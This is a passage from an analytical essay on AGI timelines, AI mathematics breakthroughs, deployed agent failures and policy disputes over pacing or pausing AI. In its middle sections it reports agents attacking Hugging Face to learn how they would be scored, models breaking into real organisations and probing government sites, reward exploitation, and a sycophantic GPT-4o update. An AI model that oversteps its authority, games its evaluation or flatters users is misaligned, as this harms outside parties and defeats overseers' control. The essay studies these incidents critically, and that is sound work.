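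| Fine-tuning on reasoning and other data | 78.1% | 62.1% | 75.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on reasoning and preferences | 79.8% | 87.6% | 92.3% |

Reinforcement learning on reasoning raised the mathematics score by 15 points, but one chat score rose by less than six points and the other fell by almost four. Both chat scores rose sharply only after the researchers added general requests and rewards based on preferences. The chat tests measure what a judge likes, so they could miss better decisions on long projects. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that training on mathematics automatically makes a model better at everything.

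Guo and colleagues used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, because longer training with them could teach the model to exploit the reward. They considered large-scale reinforcement learning on tasks without a reliable reward an open problem.

*Native Reasoning Models* (2026) tries to avoid automatic checks by rewarding reasoning that makes the model less uncertain about difficult tokens. Models with 3 and 8 billion weights kept producing long and varied reasoning during this training, while a competing method quickly got worse. But rewarding prediction requires a text to predict, which is not always available, and a model that predicts a text well may not make better decisions than its author. An AI judge rated the quality of the reasoning, so the result is only an early sign that the approach could work.

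METR's November 2026 tests suggest that the problem remains in much stronger models, which still did worse on tasks that required judgement. The broad claim could still be true despite weak transfer if developers found ways to check most valuable work automatically. A program can check whether a company's accounts balance, and a simulation can test a delivery schedule. A quick check for whether a company should enter a new market is much harder to build, because the answer may take years to become clear and the company can try only once.

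## What deployed systems do and where they fail

In 2026, AI systems solved mathematical problems that people had worked on for generations. That year, agents built by the same companies also broke into computers without authorisation. The successes support the broad claim that scaled deep learning with reinforcement learning is enough to reach AGI, although most of them were on tasks where a program can check the result. The break-ins are evidence that current training will not make such a system reliably do what its developers intend.

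### What a success cannot reveal

Nobody outside an AI laboratory knows exactly how it trains its models. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), which describes how OpenAI obtained its best-known mathematical result, gives the number of agents, the hours they took and the tokens they wrote, but nothing about the training method. The result could be due mostly to better pretraining, reinforcement learning with automatic checks, human feedback, or the software that let thousands of agents work together.

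A striking result therefore shows that a system has an ability, but not which ingredient produced it, so it can't be used to decide between the strict claim and the broad one. If the developer had added a new kind of learning without disclosing it, the result would be weaker support even for the broad claim. Failures are also ambiguous. A product may fail because the method has reached a limit or because the company used a smaller model to save money.

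### From exam questions to open problems

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level math problems with known answers. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. Epoch AI corrected the benchmark in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, reducing Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the new version and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguish between strong models.

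An open problem is a harder test because nobody knows the answer or which methods will work. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians did not know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could develop a singularity, where the speed grows without limit in a finite time, and this question was one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's Millennium Prize Problems. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force can develop a singularity.

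OpenAI had launched its agents on 1 September, after hearing a rumour that other people had solved two of the prize problems. It asked separate groups of agents to prove and to disprove that flows always stay smooth. After nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours, staff moved agents from other problems to the smoothness problem and gave them that solution. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

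Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) explains that the agents relied heavily on a strategy developed by two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The pair had built flows with singularities from an infinite series of well-behaved layers, but the force driving the combined flow was not smooth enough for the prize problem. The AI system appears to have supplied the missing step. Many good mathematicians make their careers from such steps, but supplying one is a smaller achievement than inventing the strategy.

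Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars". The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens the agents wrote across all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At that rate, the 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million.

With that many agents and an automatic check, a developer can succeed even if each agent is very unlikely to. If each of 10,000 agents had an independent 1 in 5,000 chance of finding a proof, there would be an 86% chance that at least one found it. OpenAI's agents were not independent, since they sent one another 2.7 million messages, but Lean can still identify one correct proof among thousands of failures. For work without an automatic check, people would have to judge thousands of proposals themselves.

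A computer has checked the Navier–Stokes proof, but people must still confirm that the statement in Lean means what mathematicians intended. On 11 September, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) described the problem as "apparently" settled. In November, the proof appeared correct to mathematicians, but they still had not fully vetted it, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic researcher says Claude AI produced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that a different Navier–Stokes proof was announced on 20 November and that nobody outside the team that made it had yet checked it.

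Credit for the result is also disputed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working on closely related problems with the help of several AI models, including OpenAI's. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication. It considers it unlikely that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but cannot rule it out. If that happened, the result would be weaker evidence that the system found the missing step by itself.

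### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, which it grouped into 372 families of related results. An unreleased model had worked on roughly 4,000 problems, and OpenAI published the results it considered significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. OpenAI therefore published about one family for every eleven problems the model worked on.

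Most of these results needed much less computing and steering than the Navier–Stokes result. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most came from one fixed procedure and took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking on average. If the proofs hold up, they are better evidence of general mathematical ability than one success that took much more computing on a problem staff had singled out. But OpenAI chose the problems and did not publish its prompts, so outsiders can't tell how much help the prompts contained.

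The proofs were checked unevenly. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated one argument and two papers that depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Those 17 papers are 2.4% of the total, but this counts only errors found within days. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports a company representative's statement that about half the results were released without full verification. OpenAI consulted an independent panel of mathematicians about the release, which did not endorse the findings.

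A correct proof can also be less original than it looks, and Lean can't detect this because it only checks whether the proof is valid. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results on old problems, and the company claimed that nobody had made progress on the main results for at least a decade. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

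### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, states that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function have a real part of one half. Riemann had linked the function to the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge announced that he had found a proof with Claude. He used an unreleased version of the model, according to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* He published about 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a conventional paper.

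The formal checks on this proof are unusually strong. A day later, the Lean community and the community behind Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematics library, certified that the statement and proof were correct. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they used several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect argument. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) adds that the statement exactly matches the definition already in Mathlib, so Alpöge did not prove an easier statement by mistake. Andrew Sutherland of MIT also confirmed that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms. The main theorems include a generalised version of the hypothesis for one family of functions, but not all the wider versions.

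Mathematicians still have to understand the argument. Alpöge admitted that the code was "full of garbage obviously, but compiles", according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*. He has not published a complete proof that people can read, though another mathematician has drafted a guide to the methods. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) of 4 December, the Clay Mathematics Institute called the announcement "a moment of enormous historic significance" but expected that understanding the proof would take long, hard work. It has not awarded the prize, which requires publication, a wait of at least two years after that, and general acceptance among mathematicians.

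International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge, a specialist, directed Claude towards a promising approach, and that Claude then made technical advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. In August, Claude had improved an older result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, but Anthropic said it did not expect the methods Claude had used to lead to a proof, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

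People may also have been closer to a proof than the problem's reputation suggests. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Masullo released an incomplete proof he had worked on for nearly 12 years without AI. His former doctoral adviser considered the draft credible, according to *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026).

These results are hard to reconcile with the view that neural networks can only repeat patterns close to their training examples. They are weaker evidence against Sutskever's objection about how much practice a model needs, because mathematics offers almost unlimited practice with automatic checks. They also fall short of Hassabis's definition of AGI, which requires new conjectures as well as proofs. People posed the Riemann hypothesis and chose the problems for OpenAI's agents. Claude's August result comes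 closest to an exception, since Anthropic described it as an unintended by-product of a request to work on the hypothesis.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

The games in ARC-AGI-3 are unfamiliar and come without instructions, so they test something closer to starting a new job. People can complete all the games, but the best frontier model scored 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day in September. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that presents each game to the model and returns its moves. It scored 99.9% with a second harness that used context-management features designed by OpenAI. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so in a long game the software must keep some earlier moves and shorten or discard others.

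Both scores are for the same model, so the 37-point gap came from the software around it. Astra could evidently work out almost all the games when it had the right record of what it had already tried. With the standard harness, it probably lost many points because of poor memory, not because it couldn't understand the rules. A customer buys the model and its software together, so the higher score may be a better guide to what the product can do. The lower score is the fair one for comparing developers, and the foundation uses it that way.

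The higher score weakens the objection that a network can't learn after training, at least for short tasks. Astra could master a game with useful notes, without any change to its weights. But each game has a small set of rules, and a program immediately checks whether a move worked. By contrast, an employee learns a job over months, often from colleagues who never explain their reasons for doing things. Developers may also have trained their models on similar games, since the public demonstration games showed them what to expect. The foundation does not claim that Astra is AGI.

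The agents that worked on Navier–Stokes also learned largely through text. They exchanged messages, and staff condensed their findings into new prompts. Partway through, OpenAI switched them to a version of the model that had been trained further, so the messages and prompts may not explain all of their progress. The work lasted only four days, and nobody has shown that the same approach would keep an agent improving for a year.

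### From code to finished products

AI has increased the amount of code programmers write much more than the amount of software people use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that coding activity rose by up to 180%, but releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

The missing releases have several possible explanations. Faster coding may just move the delay to other steps, since people still have to decide what to build, review the code and fix what breaks. Programmers may also use AI for small projects that they never meant to release. Downloads also depend on demand, and users may not want 30% more software. The result shows that the amount of code is a poor measure of economic value, but it isn't evidence that the models lack an ability.

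A randomised trial can better isolate the effect of AI. METR's 2025 trial randomly assigned whether 16 experienced programmers could use AI on each of 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. AI made them slower, although they thought it had made them faster. Because of the random assignment, the result can't be explained by programmers saving AI for easier tasks, but the models tested are now almost two years old. Demirer and colleagues' figures are more recent and cover later stages of production.

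Newer agents still need supervision. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that people had to intervene in over half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed in September 2026. In October, the agents completed 35% of such tasks. If people had to intervene as often that month, the agents finished fewer than one in five without help.

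In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they fit METR's finding that models have more trouble with judgement than with tasks a program can score.

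Companies also report a gap between using AI and profiting from it. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that the share of firms with revenue above $1 billion that were scaling up agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year, while the share of respondents reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Profits may follow later, as productivity gains did with electricity, but these surveys give little support to the claim that AI already does most economically valuable work.

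### The flattering update

The clearest public case of human feedback going wrong in a deployed product is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. The updated model flattered users, praised bad ideas, and encouraged users' doubts and anger.

OpenAI explained the cause in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It concluded that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward, which had kept flattery in check. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so their ratings can reward agreement even when it is bad for them.

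This is overoptimization outside the laboratory, and more ratings would not have corrected a preference that many users shared. OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. The update did well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and trusted the other results.

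The episode is strong evidence that scaling up one kind of human feedback can make a model less aligned. It is weaker evidence against human feedback in general, because OpenAI's main reward had apparently limited the problem until then. Developers could correct this mistake quickly because millions of people could see it. They might take longer to notice a model flattering its evaluators on work that few people understand.

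### Agents that exceeded their authority

The failures of 2026 were more serious because agents acted outside the limits of their tasks. In July, OpenAI agents in a security evaluation attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined in. Their main motive seemed to be finding out how the evaluation would score them.

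That motive matters for the alignment claim because a model that learns to earn high scores may treat the scoring system as part of the problem to solve, and then look for information about it in places it has no permission to access. However, METR had to infer the motive from what the agents wrote, and nobody has shown which part of their training produced it.

Later in July, Anthropic reported that its models had broken into three real organisations during evaluations its staff had misconfigured. Human error contributed, but a well-aligned agent should stay within its task even when a barrier is missing.

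Greater capability may make the problem worse. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards turned off, Astra completed an attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. This doesn't prove that Astra was more willing to break the rules, since Sol may have tried as often and failed more often, but the success rate still matters to people affected by an attack.

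OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of similar alignment failures. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. After the summer's incidents, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, and Anthropic paused the training tasks it considered riskier. These decisions suggest that both companies saw training as part of the problem, along with weak barriers around the agents.

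None of these cases tests RLHF by itself, and rewards for finishing long tasks may have taught the agents to ignore limits that human feedback had taught them to respect. But anyone who hopes that RLHF will keep a highly capable agent under control has to explain why it did not do so when combined with the other training that developers use.

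## How these views shape the dispute over how AI should be developed

Among people who expect AGI within a few years, some want their own company or country to build it first, and others want everyone to stop trying to build it. The policy they favor depends more on whether they think current training is enough to reach AGI, and whether anyone could control it, than on when they expect it to arrive.

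### Scaling up and releasing gradually

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google scale up the current recipe and sell each generation of models along the way. Altman gave OpenAI's reasons in a 2023 post, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, arguing that gradual change gives people and institutions time to adapt. He also thought it safest for AGI to come soon and then improve slowly, partly because there would be fewer spare chips available to drive a sudden leap. The approach assumes that scaling keeps producing models useful enough to pay for the next ones.

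Releasing a model exposes some of its faults. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o, users noticed flattery that the company's own tests had missed. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-6 Astra by blocking advanced cybersecurity requests for most customers. Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release* quotes Pachocki as saying that "we have to be willing to slow down or withhold further scaling" when confidence in safety is too low. OpenAI's leaders didn't need to agree about AGI to release the model. Greg Brockman, the company's president, thought it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", while Altman had just called AGI "a very poorly defined term" at best.

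Gradual release is a weaker safeguard if the most important changes happen inside the company. Unreleased models carried out the Hugging Face attack, and a developer can use a model to build its successor before customers see either one. Embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside a company with access similar to an employee's, partly address this problem. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic says it is giving six METR staff such access, and Zvi writes in *AI #197* that OpenAI now allows some form of it. But this access depends on company policy, and Anthropic has already kept METR from publishing its most important evidence.

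### Research before products

Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 on the opposite plan. Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, quotes the company's website as promising "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". The plan fits his belief that AGI needs new research, because if an idea is missing, frequent chatbot releases would mostly distract the people looking for it.

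SSI appears to have kept to its plan so far. 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) reports that the company went two years without publishing research or releasing a product, while investors valued it at $32 billion. Singh puts its total funding at $8 billion, including $5 billion from Nvidia. SSI thinks scale is not enough, but it evidently still wants a lot of computing power. In July 2026, it gained access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin computing platform, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026).

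In August, the investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast that SSI planned to release its first model that month. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) carried a similar report. As far as is publicly known, SSI has not released a model.

Sutskever has expressed doubts about SSI's plan to show nobody its system until it is superintelligent. He told Patel in November 2025 that SSI might release something earlier if timelines proved long, and that people need to see powerful AI at work to understand it. Under the plan, SSI can't learn from small public failures. But it has no customers waiting for the next version, so it can hold back a dangerous system without losing sales. Its investors may become impatient, especially if Sutskever's forecast of 5 to 20 years is right.

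### New architectures and learning from experience

LeCun left Meta and founded AMI Labs, which is working on world models. Silver left DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence to build agents that learn from their own experience. Both companies are part of a wider movement of new research laboratories. Singh cites The Economist's count of 29 in two years, which together raised $23 billion. Fewer than 35% had released a commercial product.

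LeCun also defends his design on safety grounds. A system that plans with a world model could reject any plan it predicts will break a built-in rule, which might be more dependable than training a language model to refuse. But the rule only works if the system predicts the harm, so a robot that fails to predict that a shelf will collapse could still overload it.

Silver and Sutton argue that learning from the physical world would limit how fast AI could improve itself, because experiments take time. That limit would be much weaker in programming or mathematics, where a computer can run thousands of tests an hour. Agents rewarded for outcomes might also learn to interfere with whatever measures the outcome, as the agents in the Hugging Face attack apparently tried to do.

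The scaling companies may also find the missing ideas first. If their models become good AI researchers, the companies could use them to search for new architectures with far more chips than a small laboratory has. The small laboratories' best answer is that choosing a research direction takes judgement, which METR found models still lacked when it tested them in November. But if Kokotajlo is right about 2027, the small laboratories have little time left to benefit from that weakness.

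### Publishing the weights

Some developers publish a model's weights so that anyone can run and modify it, as DeepSeek did with R1 and Meta did with its Llama models. Much of the research on whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities depended on open models, because outsiders can't retrain a model they can reach only through a company's servers. Huang has argued that people who want AI to be safe should develop it in the open.

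Publishing model weights is easiest to justify if each model is only slightly more capable than the last, because defenders then have time to prepare. A developer cannot recall weights that others have copied, and users can remove a model's safeguards with further training. If OpenAI published Astra's weights, users would probably soon train the model to stop refusing cyberattack requests.

Zuckerberg long promoted open models, but in a July 2025 letter he wrote that superintelligence was in sight and that Meta would have to be careful about what it made open. Supporters of open weights reply that secrecy would concentrate power in a few companies, and that Chinese developers publish strong models anyway. Their second argument is strong for models that only match what is already public, but much weaker for the most capable model in the world.

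### A national or international project

In November 2024, a commission that advises the United States Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI first. The proposal assumes that AGI is close enough for a state to win the race and important enough to be worth the cost. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, criticises such a project, arguing that rival states would sabotage it rather than wait to lose. Supporters can reply that rivals will try to sabotage private laboratories too, and that a government could protect its project better than a company could.

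The US government has not created such a project. On 4 October 2026, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (2026) describes it as a task force to coordinate federal efforts and keep America in the lead.

Hassabis has suggested an international research centre modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. A shared project would give countries less reason to race, but they would have to trust one another not to run secret projects. Cooperation between the United States and China is at a much earlier stage, with steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

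### Pacing the frontier

Pacing means slowing the growth of capabilities enough for safety work to keep up. Employees of AI companies published an open letter about it in July 2026, and Amodei adopted the idea in September. He wrote that a pause made little sense to him in 2023 because nobody could have used the extra time well. He thought studying the alignment of that period's weak models was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could learn much more from them.

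He also feared that more capable agents might repeat the Hugging Face attack. Within 6 to 12 months, he wrote, a similar swarm might be able to take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Under his three-step plan, companies would admit embedded evaluators, democratic countries and their companies would agree on standards and limits, and those countries would then seek agreement with authoritarian governments. Hassabis has proposed a standards body for frontier AI. Such a body could hold every developer to the same rules, making careful companies less likely to fall behind.

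In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei outlined five principles for legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* summarises them:

- Companies would have to assess risks before training advanced models or using them internally.
- Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
- Embedded evaluators would work inside each company.
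- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.
- Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

The waiting period would matter more as AI research became faster. If a company takes six months to build each new model and the wait adds to that time, Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would slow it by about 7%, and a 90-day wait by a third. If AI later cut the building time to one month, the 90-day wait would increase the time between models to four months, a slowdown of about three-quarters. The real effect would be smaller, because staff could continue their research with older models while they waited.

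Anthropic has also moved more than 100 employees from capabilities work to alignment and security and fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Amodei says no security incident prompted the delay to the company's next model, and that he will extend the delay if he is not satisfied by January.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself, especially if the company in the lead is in charge. Legislation would partly meet that objection. Le Pogam worries about government instead. Freedom Bunker reports his complaint that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who could shut it down. This is a good reason to give regulators narrow powers, subject to court review,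 but it doesn't show that companies would use the same power better.

Amodei also says that Anthropic's good practices influence its rivals more when it leads, and admits that leading speeds up the whole field. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is therefore also encouraging a race to superintelligence, and that even its best practices are far from adequate. He adds that a company could set a good example from second place.

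### Calls for a pause

Amodei considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Christiano and the AI Futures Project want developers to go further than he does.

Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September to help oversee safety. His *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) says that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make the risk of losing control of AI acceptable. He thought full automation of AI research could easily take from several months to several years. HeadTopics' *「1年以内に超知能誕生の確率は3分の1」 OpenAI財団理事が開発の一時停止を提言* reports that by mid-November he gave superintelligence about a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year, and cites AI's results in mathematics and METR's findings at Anthropic as his new evidence.

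An OpenAI board member, speaking for himself and not for the company, urged companies to pause research that makes models more capable until they could do it safely. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, quotes him on the laboratories' work on algorithms: "I think they should stop that right now." AI systems that do research could speed up work on algorithms sooner than the supply of chips, because new factories take years to build. A pause on algorithms would therefore act directly on the feedback loop he fears.

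Lifland and colleagues called for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. They think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would be extremely dangerous. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently.

The usual objection to a pause is that China would continue. Amodei estimates that American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so if the United States alone paused for a year, it could lose its whole lead. Lifland and colleagues reply that if an American company soon built a superhuman AI researcher, China could probably steal the method for training it, and perhaps the weights. If they are right, racing would not secure much of a lead either.

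The November calls also rely heavily on METR's redacted report. Mother Jones notes that OpenAI published richer data about its own models two weeks later and found only a small increase in their rate of progress. That finding weakens the case that superintelligence is months away, but it matters less to the case for preparing a pause, since governments would need time to negotiate one.

### What companies and governments have done

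In August, OpenAI stopped some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. In late September, according to the Associated Press, it paused training of its latest models after agents probed American government websites. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The pauses addressed particular problems and did not lead to a lasting slowdown.

While Anthropic delayed its next model, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google says the last one ranks first on an index of coding agents. A company that slows down alone may therefore lose its lead and have little effect on the frontier, which is why Amodei wants a law.

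Trump opposes holding AI back. In September he vowed never to "stifle" it, according to the Associated Press. In November he wrote that he was "100 percent in favor of Super Intelligence", in a post aimed mainly at states deciding whether to accept data centres. Huang has argued that gloomy predictions frighten people away from investments that would make AI safer. Nvidia would lose sales if laboratories bought fewer chips. Zvi reports that when the market fell in November, Trump intervened to have Huang reinstated as Nvidia's chief executive.

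On 29 September, after a summit with technology executives, Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that covers outside audits and controls on frontier models. Amar Ujala's *एआई की जगह ‘सुपर इंटेलिजेंस’* lists the six as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Brockman, Musk and Huang. *What’s In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, notes that such promises can still shape what people consider reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign.

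On the same day, Trump signed an executive order requiring federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order places no duties on companies. For now, the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one and could cover software as simple as a spam filter, so a law against superintelligence would need its own definition. The order also gave the president's science adviser until late November to propose a new federal definition, which only Congress could put into law.

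### The same forecast, opposite policies

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible. He concluded that the United States had to stay ahead of China, protect its laboratories from spies and prepare for a government-led project. Lifland and colleagues also expect the decisive step in 2027, when AI takes over AI research, but they want the industry to stop before that happens.

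The cases for racing and for pausing differ mainly in which danger seems greater. Suppose an adviser thinks a rushed system has a 10% chance of escaping human control, while a pause has a 40% chance of letting a hostile state win. If she considers the two outcomes equally bad, she will favour racing. Another adviser who expects AGI at the same date might reverse the percentages and favour a pause. Better evidence about alignment or China's progress might settle their disagreement, but better forecasts of when AGI will arrive would not.

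Amodei shares parts of both views. He expects powerful AI soon and wants to slow its development to gain time for safety, but he also wants to keep export controls on chips so that China does not catch up. His plan works only if the slowdown is shorter than the lead those controls preserve.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University reject both the race and the pause. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect it to transform the economy over decades. They distinguish inventing new methods from turning them into useful products, and both from widespread adoption. Hospitals, banks and factories need time to reorganise their work, and they will not give a system dangerous tasks until it has proved reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor expect many jobs to shift towards supervising AI, with people still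 in control.

They therefore want governments to make society more resilient by strengthening its defences and learning from accidents. They oppose strict limits on who can build AI, because these would concentrate it in a few companies that everyone else would depend on. The gap between the extra code AI writes and the software people download fits their view of adoption well.

But some of the dangers don't depend on widespread adoption. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in an evaluation, and a laboratory can use AI to speed up its own research without waiting for hospitals or banks to change. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that ordinary defences held up. Amodei acknowledges that nobody was hurt in the attack and that the economic damage was minimal, but he fears that more capable agents would overwhelm the same defences. The normal-technology view is therefore more convincing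 about jobs and growth than about accidents inside laboratories.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast of AGI can change when AGI arrives, because people act on it. An early date can attract investment, which pays for chips and brings AGI closer. Suppose AGI needs a hundred times as much computing power as today's largest training run. If computing power grows fourfold a year, reaching that level takes 3.3 years. If optimistic forecasts attract enough money to raise the growth to sixfold, it takes 2.6 years, about nine months less. Investors have funded SSI on such a prospect before it has a product, though the large laboratories can also point to fast-growing revenue.

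Warnings about AGI can also speed up its development. Yudkowsky had warned for years that AGI could kill everyone, but Altman wrote in 2023 that he had perhaps done more than anyone to accelerate it. He said Yudkowsky had interested people in the subject and helped DeepMind find funding. A company or government that believes a competitor is two years from AGI also has a reason to hurry.

A forecast can also prevent what it predicts. Zvi notes that timelines become longer if laboratories or governments act together to slow development. If a forecast can prompt them to do so, it is hard to publish a single accurate probability. Suppose AGI has a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 if nobody reacts, and each percentage point in a trusted public forecast lowers that chance by half a point because people become more cautious. A published forecast of 60% would then be too high, because the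 chance would fall to 30%. Only a forecast of 40% would stay accurate, because 60 − 0.5 × 40 = 40. If governments instead did nothing below 50% and imposed a long delay above it, there might be no accurate number to publish. The forecaster could avoid the problem by publishing two forecasts, one that assumes a slowdown and one that doesn't.

So far, AGI forecasts have probably sped up AI development more than they have slowed it. Companies have spent years raising money on the prospect of AGI, while the announced pauses have mostly lasted weeks. An enforceable law or an agreement with China could reverse this, but most forecasts for 2027 assume that neither will come in time.
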